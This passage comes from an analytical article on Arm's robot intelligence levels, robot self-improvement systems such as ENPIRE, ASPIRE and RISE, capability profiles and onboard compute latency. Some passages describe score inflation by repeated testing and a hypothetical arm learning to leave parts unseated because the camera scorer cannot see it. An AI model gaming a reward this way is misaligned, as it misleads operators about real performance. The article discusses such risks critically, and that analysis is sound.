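The banana result is some of the best evidence that learning can extend beyond the original tasks, but it doesn't show that practicing with blocks makes a robot better at moving bananas. The policy already moved the banana successfully 63% of the time, and it improved from there by practicing with the banana itself. The scoring method did carry over to the new object, which is useful because it let the robots practice without anyone writing a new reward.

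Companies also report large gains from this kind of training. According to The Robot Report, the robot maker Humanoid says its KinetIQ Ascend method cut failures about twentyfold after a few days of training, and that its robots could handle objects they hadn't seen before. The company believes the trend extends to 100% reliability, a prediction based partly on simulations. A twentyfold cut might, for example, reduce failures from one in 10 to one in 200, which would matter a great deal to a factory, but it doesn't show that the remaining failures will disappear.

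### Saving programs and notes

A system can also improve without changing any weights, by saving what it learns as programs and written notes. NVIDIA and researchers from several universities took this approach in ASPIRE, a framework described in TechTalks' *How Nvidia’s ASPIRE framework accelerates robot programming with self-improving AI* (2026). A language model writes a short program to control the robot. If the robot fails, the model reads a record of what happened, looks for the cause, changes the program and tests the new version. If the repair works, ASPIRE stores it in a library of skills for later tasks.

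Suppose an oily part slips out of the gripper during the drilling job. The record shows that the fingers closed, the arm rose, and the part was missing from the next camera picture. The model might add a check that the gripper still feels resistance before the arm lifts, and a second, firmer grip if it doesn't. If the arm then picks up the oily parts, the library gains a routine for slippery objects, which the next program can use even in a job unrelated to drilling.

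NVIDIA shows ASPIRE clearing a table, unscrewing a bottle cap, putting a pill in a bottle and stacking cups upside down. For the table-clearing task, Claude Opus 4.6 worked in simulation and GPT-5.5 on real hardware, and the skills transferred between robot bodies. In another demonstration, GPT-6 Astra learned to solve a Rubik's Cube on a real robot. The range of tasks is impressive, but a buyer would want to know how many attempts each one took and how often the finished program fails.

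Saved programs have an advantage over weights because an engineer can read them. If the routine for slippery parts starts crushing thin ones, the engineer can find and delete it. Finding the equivalent fault among billions of weights is much harder.

Language models make it harder to tell where a robot's improvement came from. If a manufacturer replaces the language model with a newer one, the robot may get better without having learned anything from its own work. A definition of RL5 would need to exclude such improvements, or every robot with a regularly updated language model could qualify for the top level.

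### Letting AI agents run the training

ENPIRE, a system from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, uses coding agents to automate the work of the engineers who train robots (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, *ENPIRE*, 2026). Coding agents are AI programs that write and run software with little supervision. Earlier systems mostly practiced in simulators or in games such as Minecraft, where attempts cost almost nothing, but ENPIRE's agents ran their experiments on real robots.

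People take part mainly in the first stage, when they prepare each task with the agents. They set limits on where the robot may move, and crossing a limit ends the attempt. The agents use a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write a program that scores each attempt. To check whether a zip tie has gone through its head, for instance, the program compares two camera views, because a single view can be misleading. The agents also write a routine that puts the objects back. People review all of this, and then the team freezes it so the agents can't change the rules later.

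In the second stage, the agents try to raise the success rate. They read research papers, propose a change, edit the training code, run the robot and study recordings of its failures. The researchers had eight stations, each with two arms, its own computer and its own agent. The agents shared their code through Git, a tool for tracking and combining changes, and copied one another's successful ideas.

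In one task, the robot had to insert pins into holes 4 millimeters wide. The agents explored more than 80 ideas. One of the best was to penalize the policy for straying too far from demonstrated movements, which added 10.8 percentage points. Smaller changes to the training settings and the arm's controller added around a point each.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks that include inserting pins, cutting a zip tie and pushing a T-shaped block into position. They count a task as a success if the robot finishes it within eight tries, and the robot can use what happened in one try to correct the next. If the tries were independent, a robot with only a 44% chance of success on each would reach 99% within eight, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. Recovering from mistakes matters in real work, as the researchers argue in defense of the measure, but a robot that needs several tries to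 load each part into a drilling machine will load far fewer parts than one that succeeds 99% of the time on the first try.

They also told the agents to aim for 50 successful attempts in a row. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time would achieve this in only about one in 13 sets of 50 attempts.

More robots shortened the wait but did not make the search more efficient. With eight stations, the agents learned the block-pushing task in about two hours instead of five, and pin insertion in about 40 minutes instead of more than 90. But the total robot time for block pushing rose from 5 hours to 16. The agents also processed more text per success, partly because they spent longer reading about one another's work.

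According to Xiao and colleagues, the second stage ran without human intervention, and the agents did not need permission for individual commands. They had unrestricted internet access. Nobody had to approve a change as long as the automatic score went up. This may be acceptable at a research station with strict limits on movement and grip force, but few factories would accept it. People still did some work around the experiment, as Xiao and colleagues thank five people for operating the fleet.

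### Improvement or rehearsal?

By late 2026, Chinese robotics writers were arguing about whether such results counted as self-improvement. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026) compares a robot in a simulator to a video-game player who can reload a saved game without limit. The robot can explore a task in advance, reset the scene after each failure and edit its script until it works. The article asks what happens if the robot cannot rehearse.

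The objection partly applies to ENPIRE. For the more delicate tasks, its reset routine places the robot at the start of the hardest step, such as holding a pin just above the hole. This makes practice efficient, but a high score covers less of the job than a customer might assume. In the drilling job, the equivalent would be returning the part to the gripper, correctly oriented and directly over the clamp, before every attempt.

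The block-pushing results also show how much easier it is to learn where resets are perfect. All three agents compared (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) solved the task in simulation, but two failed on real robots, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts. These agents ran on models from earlier in 2026, so newer ones may do better, but the real world would still be difficult.

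Repeated testing can inflate a score. A chart on the project page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* tracks the best success rate each agent had found so far, averaged over the team, so repeating a test can raise the figure but never lower it. The largest gain on the chart, 12.5 points, appears at a step labeled "re-evaluate" rather than at a change in the training method. If the agents simply tested an existing policy again, that gain reflects measurement noise.

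ENPIRE's simulation tests deal with part of the problem. The final programs could not reset the scene or look up the correct answer, and each ran only once per episode. ENPIRE tested all methods on the same 40 scenes, but it also drew its smaller diagnostic tests from those scenes. If the agents revised their programs after seeing the diagnostic results, they had already practiced on some of the final test.

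Some evidence also suggests that the agents did more than rehearse. ENPIRE's resets vary the starting positions, and for inserting graphics cards into a motherboard, the positions varied much more than in earlier work. The agents also wrote notes on what they had learned from pin insertion and passed them to agents starting on the graphics cards. The researchers deleted the earlier recordings and trained models, so only the notes carried over, and the new agents reached a high success rate. This looks like general learning, though the paper's main text doesn't compare the result with a run without the notes.

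Ghasemipour and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer by moving a model trained on real robots to a simulated table. Its success rate there was only 22% at first, but rose to 59% after a small amount of practice. The model could evidently learn in surroundings that differed from those in its training data, but it still needed practice there.

雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reports that Manifold AI's WorldScape R²SI scored 46.58 on the RoboDojo-Agent test, against 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra, and presents the result as a landmark for self-evolving robots. These scores compare the two systems' performance but don't measure whether either system improved itself. To show that a system did, its developers would have to report its score before and after learning, the number of attempts in between, and its performance on scenes it had never seen.

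On the evidence so far, both sides are partly right. These systems do more than memorize a fixed sequence of movements, because the real scenes differ each time. But most of their gains come on tasks they have practiced many times, with the scene restored between attempts. A factory robot rarely gets to start over like this, for example after it drops a part into the drilling machine.

### A separate ladder for recursive self-improvement

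Much of this argument concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at the process of improving itself. Suppose the drilling arm takes 1,000 attempts to learn to handle oily parts. If it then needs another 1,000 for thin parts and 1,000 for hot ones, it is improving. If it needs only 500 for thin parts and 250 for hot ones, it may also be getting better at learning.

The paper *The Last AI Built by Humans* proposes five levels of self-improvement, L1 to L5. The columnist Chen Youwen applies them to robots in DoNews' *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司* (2026). Chen places the leading public robot systems mostly at L2 and L3, finds L4 mainly in simulation, and thinks stable recursive improvement is still some way off.

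The labels L1 to L5 are easy to confuse with Arm's. RL0 to RL4 describe how a robot behaves, while L1 to L5 all concern improvement. A robot could meet a loose reading of RL5 but reach only L2 on the other scale, so a seller who shortened "RL5" to "L5" would be making a much larger claim.

Chen suggests judging a robot company by how long it takes to turn a problem found in the real world into a tested ability in the next version. This is a good practical measure because nobody has to decide whether the process is truly recursive. But it applies to the whole company, including its engineers, so it provides little evidence of the robot's own level.

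Peng Kunfang reaches a similar conclusion in DoNews' *RSI 是一个好概念，但有些实话还是要说* (2026), after talking to technical executives at AgiBot and several other robotics companies. Peng considers the progress real but thinks that most of it is ordinary self-improvement and that the recursive part is still unproven. The column also cites Google's Jeff Dean, who distinguishes between improving toward a measurable goal and improving the system that comes up with the proposals.

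ENPIRE is close to that boundary. Its agents improve the code that trains a robot, and their notes can help with a later task. But they don't retrain the language models they run on, so their new ideas still come from the same models.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that recursive improvement will spread easily from mathematics and programming to the physical world. According to Peng, LeCun says that software can check a proof or a program quickly, whereas real experiments take time. The robot results partly support this. Adding stations made ENPIRE faster, but the robots still had to move real objects, and the agents spent part of their time waiting, reading and debugging. Practice in a world model, as in RISE, avoids much of the delay, but the robot then depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

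### What can go wrong after delivery

A robot that learns a new skill may lose an old one, because training for the new skill changes weights that the old one relied on. Yang and colleagues measured this problem in RISE by varying the share of older recordings in the training data. With 60% older data, the robot completed the brick-sorting task in 50% of attempts. With 10%, it completed the task in only 5%, and even its success at picking up and placing bricks fell from 90% to 15%. Too much older data also reduced performance, with a completion rate of 30% when the share was 90%. A factory that lets a robot practice on a new part would therefore have to retest it on the old ones.

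A robot may also learn the wrong behavior if its performance is scored incorrectly. Suppose a camera above the clamp checks that the notched end is in place but can't see whether the part sits all the way down. The arm may learn to leave parts slightly raised, because this takes less time and scores as well as loading them properly. Its measured success would rise while the drill ruined more parts.

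Ghasemipour and colleagues had a similar problem when a simulated robot had to push a peg fully into a socket. The cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end. The researchers added a small bonus for pushing the peg all the way in, which was easy because a simulator records the exact position of every object. A real workstation would need another sensor to detect this.

Shared updates can spread a fault through a whole fleet. In ENPIRE, agents copy promising changes from one another, so a good idea quickly reaches all eight stations, but a bad one could spread the same way. If an arm that loads 450 parts an hour learns a habit that ruins one part in 100, it wastes 36 parts in an eight-hour shift. If 200 such arms receive the same update, they waste 7,200. Grisenthwaite's manifesto doesn't explain how a fleet's owner should control such updates.

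Software companies usually limit this risk by sending an update to a few machines first and keeping the old version ready to restore. Robot makers could do the same, and could store each new skill as a separate, numbered module so that removing one doesn't change the others. Separating skills is easier with ASPIRE's programs than with one large set of weights.

Frequent changes also make past testing less useful. To be about 95% confident that an arm causes a certain fault less than once in 1,000 loads, an engineer needs roughly 3,000 loads without the fault. At 450 loads an hour, that takes less than seven hours. But if the arm updates itself every night, the count starts again each morning. For a dangerous event that might occur once a year, no version would run long enough to provide the evidence. Regulators face the same problem when they approve a machine that later changes.

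The safest design includes some parts that learning can't change. ENPIRE's agents can't alter the robot's movement limits, and its grippers limit how hard they squeeze, so a failed insertion usually ends in a harmless stall. In the drilling cell, the light curtain should stay fixed equipment however much the arm learns.

### Which systems would qualify

All four systems meet the loose reading, but none has been shown to meet the strict one, and they fall short in different ways.

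| System | What changes | Best sign of carry-over | What is missing for a strict RL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Model weights | Imagined practice improves work on a real robot | Learning stops before the robot starts work |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Model weights | The scoring method worked for an unfamiliar banana | A person resets some scenes, and each new task needs practice |
| ASPIRE | Programs and saved skills | Skills moved between robot bodies | Evidence of steady gains in daily work |
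| ENPIRE | Training code and the policies it produces | Notes from pin insertion helped start a new task | Use outside prepared stations with automatic resets |

ASPIRE comes closest to a robot that improves its strategies with experience, because it can keep a lesson from one job and apply it in another. ENPIRE comes closest to improving without human help, but only after people have prepared the task. RISE has the clearest comparison with other training methods, but its claim to RL5 is the weakest because most of its practice happens in a data center.

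The strict reading leads to an odd result for robots that finish learning before they are sold. Suppose a manufacturer uses ENPIRE to develop a policy for loading the drilling machine, then freezes the policy and ships it to a customer. The development process may count as self-improving, but the arm in the customer's factory doesn't learn. If its policy simply turns each camera image into a movement, the arm could even be an RL0 robot.

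## The capability profile that goes with a level

A single level can describe a robot poorly. For example, an arm that learned its job before delivery can still work at RL0. The second half of Arm's framework, the capability profile, describes each area of a robot separately. In GamesBeat's text of the manifesto, Grisenthwaite calls it a view of "where that intelligence is expressed across the system".

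He names twelve areas without defining them. The definitions and groups below are plain readings of his terms:

- Sensing: perception is recognizing objects, people and surroundings from sensor data, and localization is working out where the robot itself is.
- Moving: motion is getting the robot's body from one place to another, and manipulation is grasping and handling objects.
- Choosing: decision-making is selecting what to do next, and learning is getting better through examples or experience.
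- Dealing with people: interaction covers how the robot communicates with people and responds to them.
- Preventing harm: safety is avoiding injury and damage, and security is keeping out anyone who might take control of the robot or steal its data.
- Fitting into an organization: lifecycle management covers updates, maintenance and retirement. Interoperability is working with other machines and software, and ecosystem integration is fitting in with the suppliers, tools and services the owner already uses.

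Interoperability and ecosystem integration overlap, and Grisenthwaite doesn't explain how they differ. He introduces the areas with "such as", so Arm could add more.

The six levels suit some areas better than others. Perception can plausibly be contextual, but it is hard to imagine what cognitive interoperability would be. Safety already has its own scale in ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The standard ranks safety functions from performance level a to e by how rarely they fail dangerously. A white paper from Arm and the chip designer EnSilica outlines robot-controller chips that aim for level d, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Because the rating measures reliability, a safety function can score very well even if it only follows a simple fixed rule.

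Capability profiles are older than Arm's framework. Linjawi and Moore (2018) proposed them in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy for Characterizing Robots* as a way to match robots to jobs. They took many of their ability levels from the Multi-Annual Roadmap, a European planning document, and wanted job requirements laid out in the same way. Linjawi later developed the idea in a thesis as the "Robot Capability Profile". Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, has built a comparable tool for humanoids. It is unclear whether Arm drew on any of this work.

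### Reading a profile in its setting

Grisenthwaite wants each profile linked to the use case, operating context, human role and assurance expectations. The human role is close to what he elsewhere calls the supervision model. He mentions hospital robots that move supplies, and a hypothetical example of one can show why these links matter.

Suppose a hospital buys ten robots, each a wheeled cabinet with locked drawers. The use case is carrying medicines and laboratory samples between the pharmacy and the wards. The robots share corridors and elevators with patients, visitors and moving beds. One remote operator watches all ten and takes over when a robot gets stuck, and nurses unload the drawers. Before the robots start work, the hospital wants evidence that they stop in time and never open a drawer for the wrong person.

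The supervision model alone can determine whether the plan works. If each robot gets stuck twice an hour and the operator needs three minutes to free it, ten robots take up the operator's whole hour. A robot that gets stuck while the operator is freeing another has to wait, perhaps in the middle of a corridor. With five robots of the same profile, the operator would be busy for only half the hour.

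The operating context matters just as much, because a hospital can't judge from a profile whether a robot is good enough until someone specifies where it will work. In a basement corridor at night, where the robot meets only trained staff, it may be enough to treat everyone as an obstacle and go around them. That may not be enough on a ward, where a confused patient may follow the robot or hold on to it.

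The areas that matter most also vary by job. Grisenthwaite suggests that a public-safety robot may need particularly clear expectations for supervision, resilience, security, fallback behavior and accountability. Of these, only security is on his list of twelve areas. Supervision and accountability largely concern the people responsible for the robot, so it makes sense to describe them alongside the profile rather than inside it.

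### A profile for the hospital robot

The ratings in this table are illustrative. Each area has its own RL level, though Grisenthwaite doesn't specify whether it should. The ratings are based on the outward signs suggested earlier for RL0 to RL4 and on the loose reading of RL5, under which any lasting improvement from the robot's own attempts counts.

| Area | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | RL3 | Distinguishes a patient with a walking frame from a nurse in a hurry |
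| Localization | RL2 | Finds its position again when parked beds hide its usual landmarks |
| Motion | RL2 | Steers around people and takes another route if a corridor is blocked |
| Manipulation | RL0 | Has no arm and only unlocks a drawer when it reads the right badge |
| Decision-making | RL2 | Reorders its deliveries when an elevator fails, but can't recognize that a ward is dealing with an emergency |
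| Learning | RL5 | Finds better ways to dock with its charger after failed attempts, and keeps them |
| Interaction | RL3 | Gives patients more time and simpler spoken messages than staff |
| Safety | RL0 | Stops the wheels when a laser scanner detects anything too close |
| Security | RL0 | Accepts only commands and updates with a valid digital signature |
| Lifecycle management | RL1 | Plans charging and maintenance around the next day's deliveries |
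| Interoperability | RL0 | Calls elevators and opens doors with fixed messages |
| Ecosystem integration | RL0 | Sends fault reports to the maintenance contractor in a fixed format |

The five RL0 entries don't all mean the same thing. The robot can't pick anything up, so RL0 in manipulation is a real limit, and a blank might describe it better. In safety and security, RL0 is a sensible choice, as with the light curtain in the drilling cell.

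A high level in one area of the profile does not mean that the robot performs well there. A robot with RL3 perception could still mistake a visitor for a nurse several times a day, so a useful profile would also need figures for speed, accuracy and failure rates. On Arm's page, PSYONIC's chief executive, Aadeel Akhtar, says he hopes the framework can connect capabilities such as dexterity to real uses and system requirements. Doing that for a robotic hand would take measurements as well as a level.

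### Which single level should it carry?

A salesperson will probably want to put one level on the brochure. The profile supports at least four answers:

| Rule | Result for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Lowest area | RL0 |
| Highest area | RL5 |
| Average of all areas | 1.5, between RL1 and RL2 |
| Lowest of the areas where the job needs more than fixed rules | RL2 |

The manifesto, Henry's announcement and Arm's web page don't include a rule for choosing among these, so any rule Arm has is in the documentation it offers for download. Without an agreed rule, two makers could sell identical robots as RL0 and RL5 and both defend their labels.

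Setting a robot's overall level by its highest-rated area is the easiest rule to dismiss. It would put the hospital robot at the top of the scale because it docks well with its charger, and a nurse who read "RL5" might reasonably expect it to notice an emergency.

Setting a robot's level by its lowest area seems safer, because a job fails if any step in it fails. If a robot finds the right ward on 99% of trips, gets through the crowd on 99% and opens the right drawer on 80%, it completes only about 78% of deliveries. Pecora describes robotics as becoming an "integration-centric" discipline, which fits this dependence between a robot's parts.

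But a robot's least sophisticated part is often not its least reliable. The badge reader is RL0 and might work 9,999 times in 10,000. Under this rule, the maker would also have to replace the simple safety stop with something more sophisticated before the robot could rise above RL0, which would make the robot harder to trust.

The fourth rule works best because it takes the job into account. Deliveries require safety and interoperability, since the robot has to use elevators to reach the wards. But fixed rules are good enough for both, so the fourth rule leaves these two capabilities out. It counts perception, localization, motion, decision-making and interaction, and the lowest of these is RL2.

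If the hospital also wants the robot to take boxes from the pharmacy shelves, manipulation also counts, and the robot's level falls to RL0. A level obtained this way therefore applies to a particular robot doing a particular job, as in "RL2 for ward deliveries". Someone still has to decide which areas count, and a maker has an incentive to leave out the weak ones, so it would be fairer for the buyer to choose the areas before seeing the profile.

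### Why an average is unsound

The hospital robot's twelve levels add up to 18, so their average is 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5, halfway between RL1 and RL2. Small choices about the list therefore decide which level the average rounds to. If the maker leaves manipulation blank because the robot has no arm, the average rises to 18 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.6, which rounds to RL2. If it leaves learning blank instead, the average falls to 13 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.2, which rounds to RL1. If it merges security, interoperability and ecosystem integration into one RL0 entry, the average rises to 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8, which rounds to RL2.

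The main problem with averaging the levels is that they are ordered categories, and a better list wouldn't change that. RL3 ranks above RL2, but Arm doesn't say how far apart they are. An average treats every step as equal, so going from reacting to planning counts as much as going from reasoning to self-improvement.

A buyer can't always tell which of two robots is more capable by averaging their levels, because the level numbers only indicate an order. Suppose robot A is RL2 in both perception and decision-making, while robot B is RL3 in perception and RL0 in decision-making. Using the level numbers, A averages 2 and B averages 1.5, so A ranks higher. But if the step to RL3, taking account of people, is much larger than the steps before it, someone could just as fairly assign RL0, RL1, RL2 and RL3 the values 0, 1, 2 and 5, which keep the levels in the same order. B would then average 2.5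 and rank above A, which would still average 2.

The median avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the entries. But the hospital robot's two middle entries are RL1 and RL2, so the median doesn't give it a single level. The median also requires levels in different areas to be comparable, and there is little reason to think they are.

Levels are hard to compare across abilities. In the scheme by Linjawi and Moore, learning has 16 levels, decisional autonomy 12, grasping nine and task adaptability five. Level 5 is therefore the top of the scale for task adaptability but less than a third of the way up for learning. Converting levels to percentages wouldn't help, since halfway up the grasping scale has no natural equivalent in learning. Arm's levels look comparable because they have the same names in every area, but contextual perception and contextual security may have only the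 word "contextual" in common.

An average also lets strengths offset weaknesses. The hospital robot's charger routine adds as much to its total as localization and perception combined, but it can't make up for getting lost or failing to notice patients.

A hospital may still find it convenient to give points for each level and add them up, with, for example, ten points for contextual perception and none for learning. This is reasonable as long as everyone understands that the points reflect the hospital's priorities and that another buyer would need different points.

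Often there is no need to reduce the profile to a single level. With requirements and capabilities laid out in the same way, as Linjawi and Moore wanted, the hospital could list the level it requires in each area and compare that list with the robot's profile. If it requires RL3 decision-making, so that the robot keeps clear of a ward during an emergency, it will see that the robot is one level short. The hospital might also set a maximum level, such as RL0 for safety stops.

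### Do the six levels form one ladder?

On a cumulative scale, a robot at any level has all the abilities of the levels below. Social scientists call this a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who studied such patterns in questionnaires in the 1940s. An arithmetic test is a rough example, since most pupils who can do long division can also subtract.

Arm's names for the levels above RL0 suggest five abilities: planning, adapting, using context, reasoning and self-improvement. If a robot could have any mix of these, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A scale that adds one ability at each level includes only six of them, from none to all five. Many of the other 26 may be rare, because some abilities support others. For instance, it is hard to interpret a vague order without knowing something about the situation.

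Learning fits the scale least well. The hospital robot learns from its failures at the charger, but it would learn just as well if it couldn't tell a patient from a chair. The robot trained by Yang and colleagues got better at packing a backpack without needing to be aware of the people nearby. Spider's Web gives several examples of confusing claims, including one about a humanoid that learned a new action after 20 attempts. A buyer can't tell from that claim whether the humanoid would stop for a child.

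Conversely, a robot whose maker freezes its software before delivery might reach RL4 without learning anything on the job. Learning and context therefore seem to be separate dimensions.

Unlike Arm's scale, other schemes don't put learning at the top. Robotic Technology Inc. describes an older control framework, 4D/RCS, that includes learning in "deliberative intelligence", which Arm places at RL1. According to 李, China's 2025 standard for humanoids pairs learning with decision-making in one of its four dimensions. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which has five levels of self-improvement, treats learning as a separate subject. These schemes had different purposes, so they don't prove Arm wrong, but they show that Arm could have ordered the capabilities differently.

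Progress in robotics is uneven too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot policies across several benchmarks. From August 2025 to August 2026, the overall index rose 2.4-fold, but precision tasks showed no measurable progress. In the next three months, the index rose more than ninefold and the leader's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold. These figures measure performance, not sophistication, so they aren't direct evidence that a robot can be at different Arm levels for different abilities. But abilities that advance at such different rates are hard to summarize in a single number, and any profile of them would need a date.

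### What is left for the headline number

Arm's capability profile records a robot's level in each area, which is a good reply to the objection that a single scale can't show differences between areas. Grisenthwaite presents the levels and the areas as "two complementary views". A profile can list a robot at RL5 for learning and RL0 for manipulation without contradiction, and a buyer can see both entries.

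The reply defends the framework as a whole, but it makes the headline level less informative. If RL5 no longer implies the abilities of RL3, a hospital can't conclude from an RL5 rating that the robot notices patients. The overlap between RL5 and the learning area also makes some entries ambiguous. RL3 in learning might mean that a robot learns about its surroundings, or that it learns differently depending on who is present.

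Arm could avoid this by ending the main scale at RL4 and describing self-improvement only under learning in the profile. The hospital robot's entry might then state what it can improve, where and with whose approval, which would be more informative than "RL5". Arm would lose the appeal of a scale that leads up to self-improving machines, but the five remaining levels would come closer to a true ranking.

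A headline level would still be useful for narrowing a search. A hospital choosing a ward delivery robot from forty brochures could rule out every robot below RL2 and read the profiles of the rest. This works only if all the makers rate their robots for the same job and by the same rule. Even then, the hospital might miss a simple robot that does the job well.

The levels may also work better as a rough guide to where the industry is going. Grisenthwaite wants the framework to help describe what future robots may need to do. A broad sequence from reacting to reasoning is good enough for that, even if individual robots don't follow it.

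Henry has a more technical use in mind, in which the levels connect what a robot does to what its hardware must provide, such as memory and fast responses. For the hospital robot, though, the headline level could lead engineers to focus on the wrong part of the machine. A server could spend hours overnight working out a better way for the robot to dock, while the robot's RL3 perception has to keep up with people walking past.

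## What each level demands of a robot's computers

Henry lists six system requirements that the framework will connect to a robot's behavior. In ordinary engineering terms, they mean the following:

- Latency is the delay between sensing something and acting on it.
- Compute placement is where the processors are: inside the robot, on a server nearby or in a distant data center.
- Memory is how much data the computer can hold, such as a map or a model's weights, and how quickly it can read that data.
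- Power is how many watts the computer draws. On a mobile robot this drains the battery and produces heat. In Constellation Research's *Arm steps up physical AI efforts, bridges edge, cloud AI*, Henry says that a robot's computer has to be as light as possible, and that cooling needs its own design.
- Determinism is whether a program always finishes within a known time. A program that averages 10 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second is fast without being deterministic.
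- Safety, for a computer, means that the functions that prevent injury keep working when other software is slow or has crashed.

Henry doesn't give figures for any level, such as a maximum latency for RL2 or a minimum memory for RL4. 李 repeats the list, also without figures. If Arm has set any, they are in the documentation it offers for download.

Fixed values would be awkward for Arm because, in GamesBeat's text, Grisenthwaite says robotics will not converge on one hardware architecture or "one cloud-edge relationship", and that some systems will be designed for low latency and others for safety, cost or energy. If RL4 required a certain amount of memory inside the robot, that would dictate how to build the robot. Arm could instead set a maximum time for the robot to respond to a person, wherever the computing happens. But the right maximum depends on how fast the robot moves and who is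 nearby, and RL4 specifies neither.

### Several loops at once

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Engineers give its rate in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A robot runs several loops at once because a slipping foot needs a response far sooner than a change of delivery route. Typical rates are:

- Motor control, at about 1,000 Hz or more, corrects the force or position at each joint. Late corrections can make a joint shake.
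- Balance and collision response, at hundreds of hertz, keeps a legged robot upright and makes an arm yield when it hits something.
- Motion planning, at roughly 2 to 100 Hz, chooses the next stretch of movement.
- Slow reasoning, at 10 Hz or less, interprets the scene and the instruction. A large general-purpose model may take several seconds over one answer.

Recent vision-language-action systems often split the last two jobs between models. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a large model reasons at 5 to 10 Hz while a smaller one reacts to the newest camera images at a higher rate. Helix, which Figure announced for its humanoids in 2025, runs the large model at 7 to 9 Hz and the small one at 200 Hz. *KinetIQ*, from the company Humanoid, has four layers, ranging from high-frequency control of the whole body to coordination of several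 robots.

A slow model can still produce smooth movement if each answer contains many steps. The model π0, for example, can return 50 future movements at a time. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot calls π0 only once every 500 milliseconds, although each answer takes 100 milliseconds or less.

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 such models could keep up on computers small enough to fit in a robot. Their simulated robot made 20 movements a second, so a model had to spend less than 50 milliseconds of computing on each. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots, 10 of 19 configurations managed this before any optional tuning. A model that takes one second to produce 50 movements would pass, at 20 milliseconds each, even though the last movement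 would be based on a picture more than three seconds old.

### How far a robot travels before it reacts

Suppose the hospital delivery robot drives down a corridor at 1.5 meters per second, a brisk walking pace, and its large model takes 0.5 seconds to answer. While the model works, the robot covers

distance = speed × time = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 meters.

The delay can be twice as long. If a patient steps out just after the camera has taken a picture, the model first finishes processing that picture, which shows an empty corridor, and then needs another 0.5 seconds for the new one. By then the robot has covered 1.5 meters without slowing down. If it brakes at 2 meters per second squared, it needs another 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 0.56 meters to stop.

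If the patient is 1.5 meters ahead, the robot hits them at full speed, but it would have stopped about 19 centimeters short if they had stepped out just before the camera took its picture. A hospital can't accept a robot whose safety depends on that timing.

If a laser scanner instead triggers the brakes by a fixed rule within 0.05 seconds, the robot covers about 8 centimeters before it brakes and stops after 64 centimeters in all, well short of the patient. The large model can then take longer to reason, because nobody's safety depends on when it finishes.

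A faster model would shorten only part of the delay. With a call every 0.5 seconds, as on π0's schedule, and an answer 0.1 seconds later, the robot could still travel 0.9 meters before reacting. Some answers may also take much longer than usual. If a model usually takes 0.1 seconds but one call in 1,000 takes 2 seconds, a robot that calls it continuously will get a slow answer about every two minutes and travel 3 meters while it waits. Engineers therefore have to design for the longest delay, not the average, and that delay is much easier to limit for a short fixed rule than for a large model.

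The rule also needs a processor that the model can't slow down. Arm's *Building the systems behind the next generation of intelligent robots* says that motor control needs predictable timing, and that safety monitoring needs priority and isolation from other work. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes one such division, in which an AI agent can only send the robot structured requests, such as a request to use a listed capability, while the low-level safety checks stay on the robot. GEdgeBot, a multilingual service robot in *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026), uses a microcontroller (a small, predictable processor) for simple, bounded movements and runs its AI on a separate chip.

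A safety loop that relies on a scanner near the floor may miss a tabletop that sticks out at chest height, so the robot still needs slower software that interprets the scene. Stopping can also be unsafe. A wheeled cabinet can cut power to its motors, but a humanoid that did the same would fall over, perhaps onto the patient, so its balance loop has to keep running during an emergency stop.

### On the robot, on a nearby server or in the cloud

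Jiang and colleagues calculated how quickly π0 could respond when run in different places. The server and cloud figures below assume a B100, a powerful NVIDIA data-center processor, and include the time to send pictures to the processor and movements back to the robot.

| Where the model runs | Delay per answer | Energy | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | 53 ms | Drains the robot's battery | The model keeps working |
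| Nearby server, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | The server uses mains power | The robot needs a simpler policy on board, or must stop |
| Cloud, over a fast wired link | 23 ms | The data center uses mains power | Same as for a nearby server |
| Distant cloud, over 4G | 273 ms | Same as above | Same, and drops are more likely |

At 1.5 meters per second, the robot travels about 1 centimeter during the shortest of these delays and 41 centimeters during the longest. Sending the pictures to a much faster processor therefore usually saves more time than the network adds, unless the connection is poor.

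These figures are optimistic because they assume nearly ideal software. When Jiang and colleagues checked their method against a carefully tuned program on a desktop graphics card, the program reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. Ordinary software does much worse. Xu and colleagues measured delays of 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds on a Jetson Thor, depending on the model. Adamopoulos and colleagues also found servers faster, by up to about three times, compared with roughly six times in the table. They used different server processors, so the results don't contradict each other.

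Overlapping the calls can make a slow connection look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, with a distant cloud server over 4G, sending new pictures before the previous answer returns would raise the rate from under 4 answers a second to about 50. But each answer would still be 273 milliseconds old when it arrived, so a buyer who saw only "50 Hz" on a data sheet would think the robot reacts faster than it does.

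Onboard computing can use a lot of energy. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which it cut a robot's battery life by up to 45%. The loss depends heavily on how much power the rest of the robot uses. If a small delivery robot has a 1,000 watt-hour battery and uses 100 watts for its wheels and sensors, it runs for 10 hours. An 80-watt computer reduces that to about 5.6 hours. A larger machine that already uses 1,000 watts would lose only 7% of its running time to the same computer.

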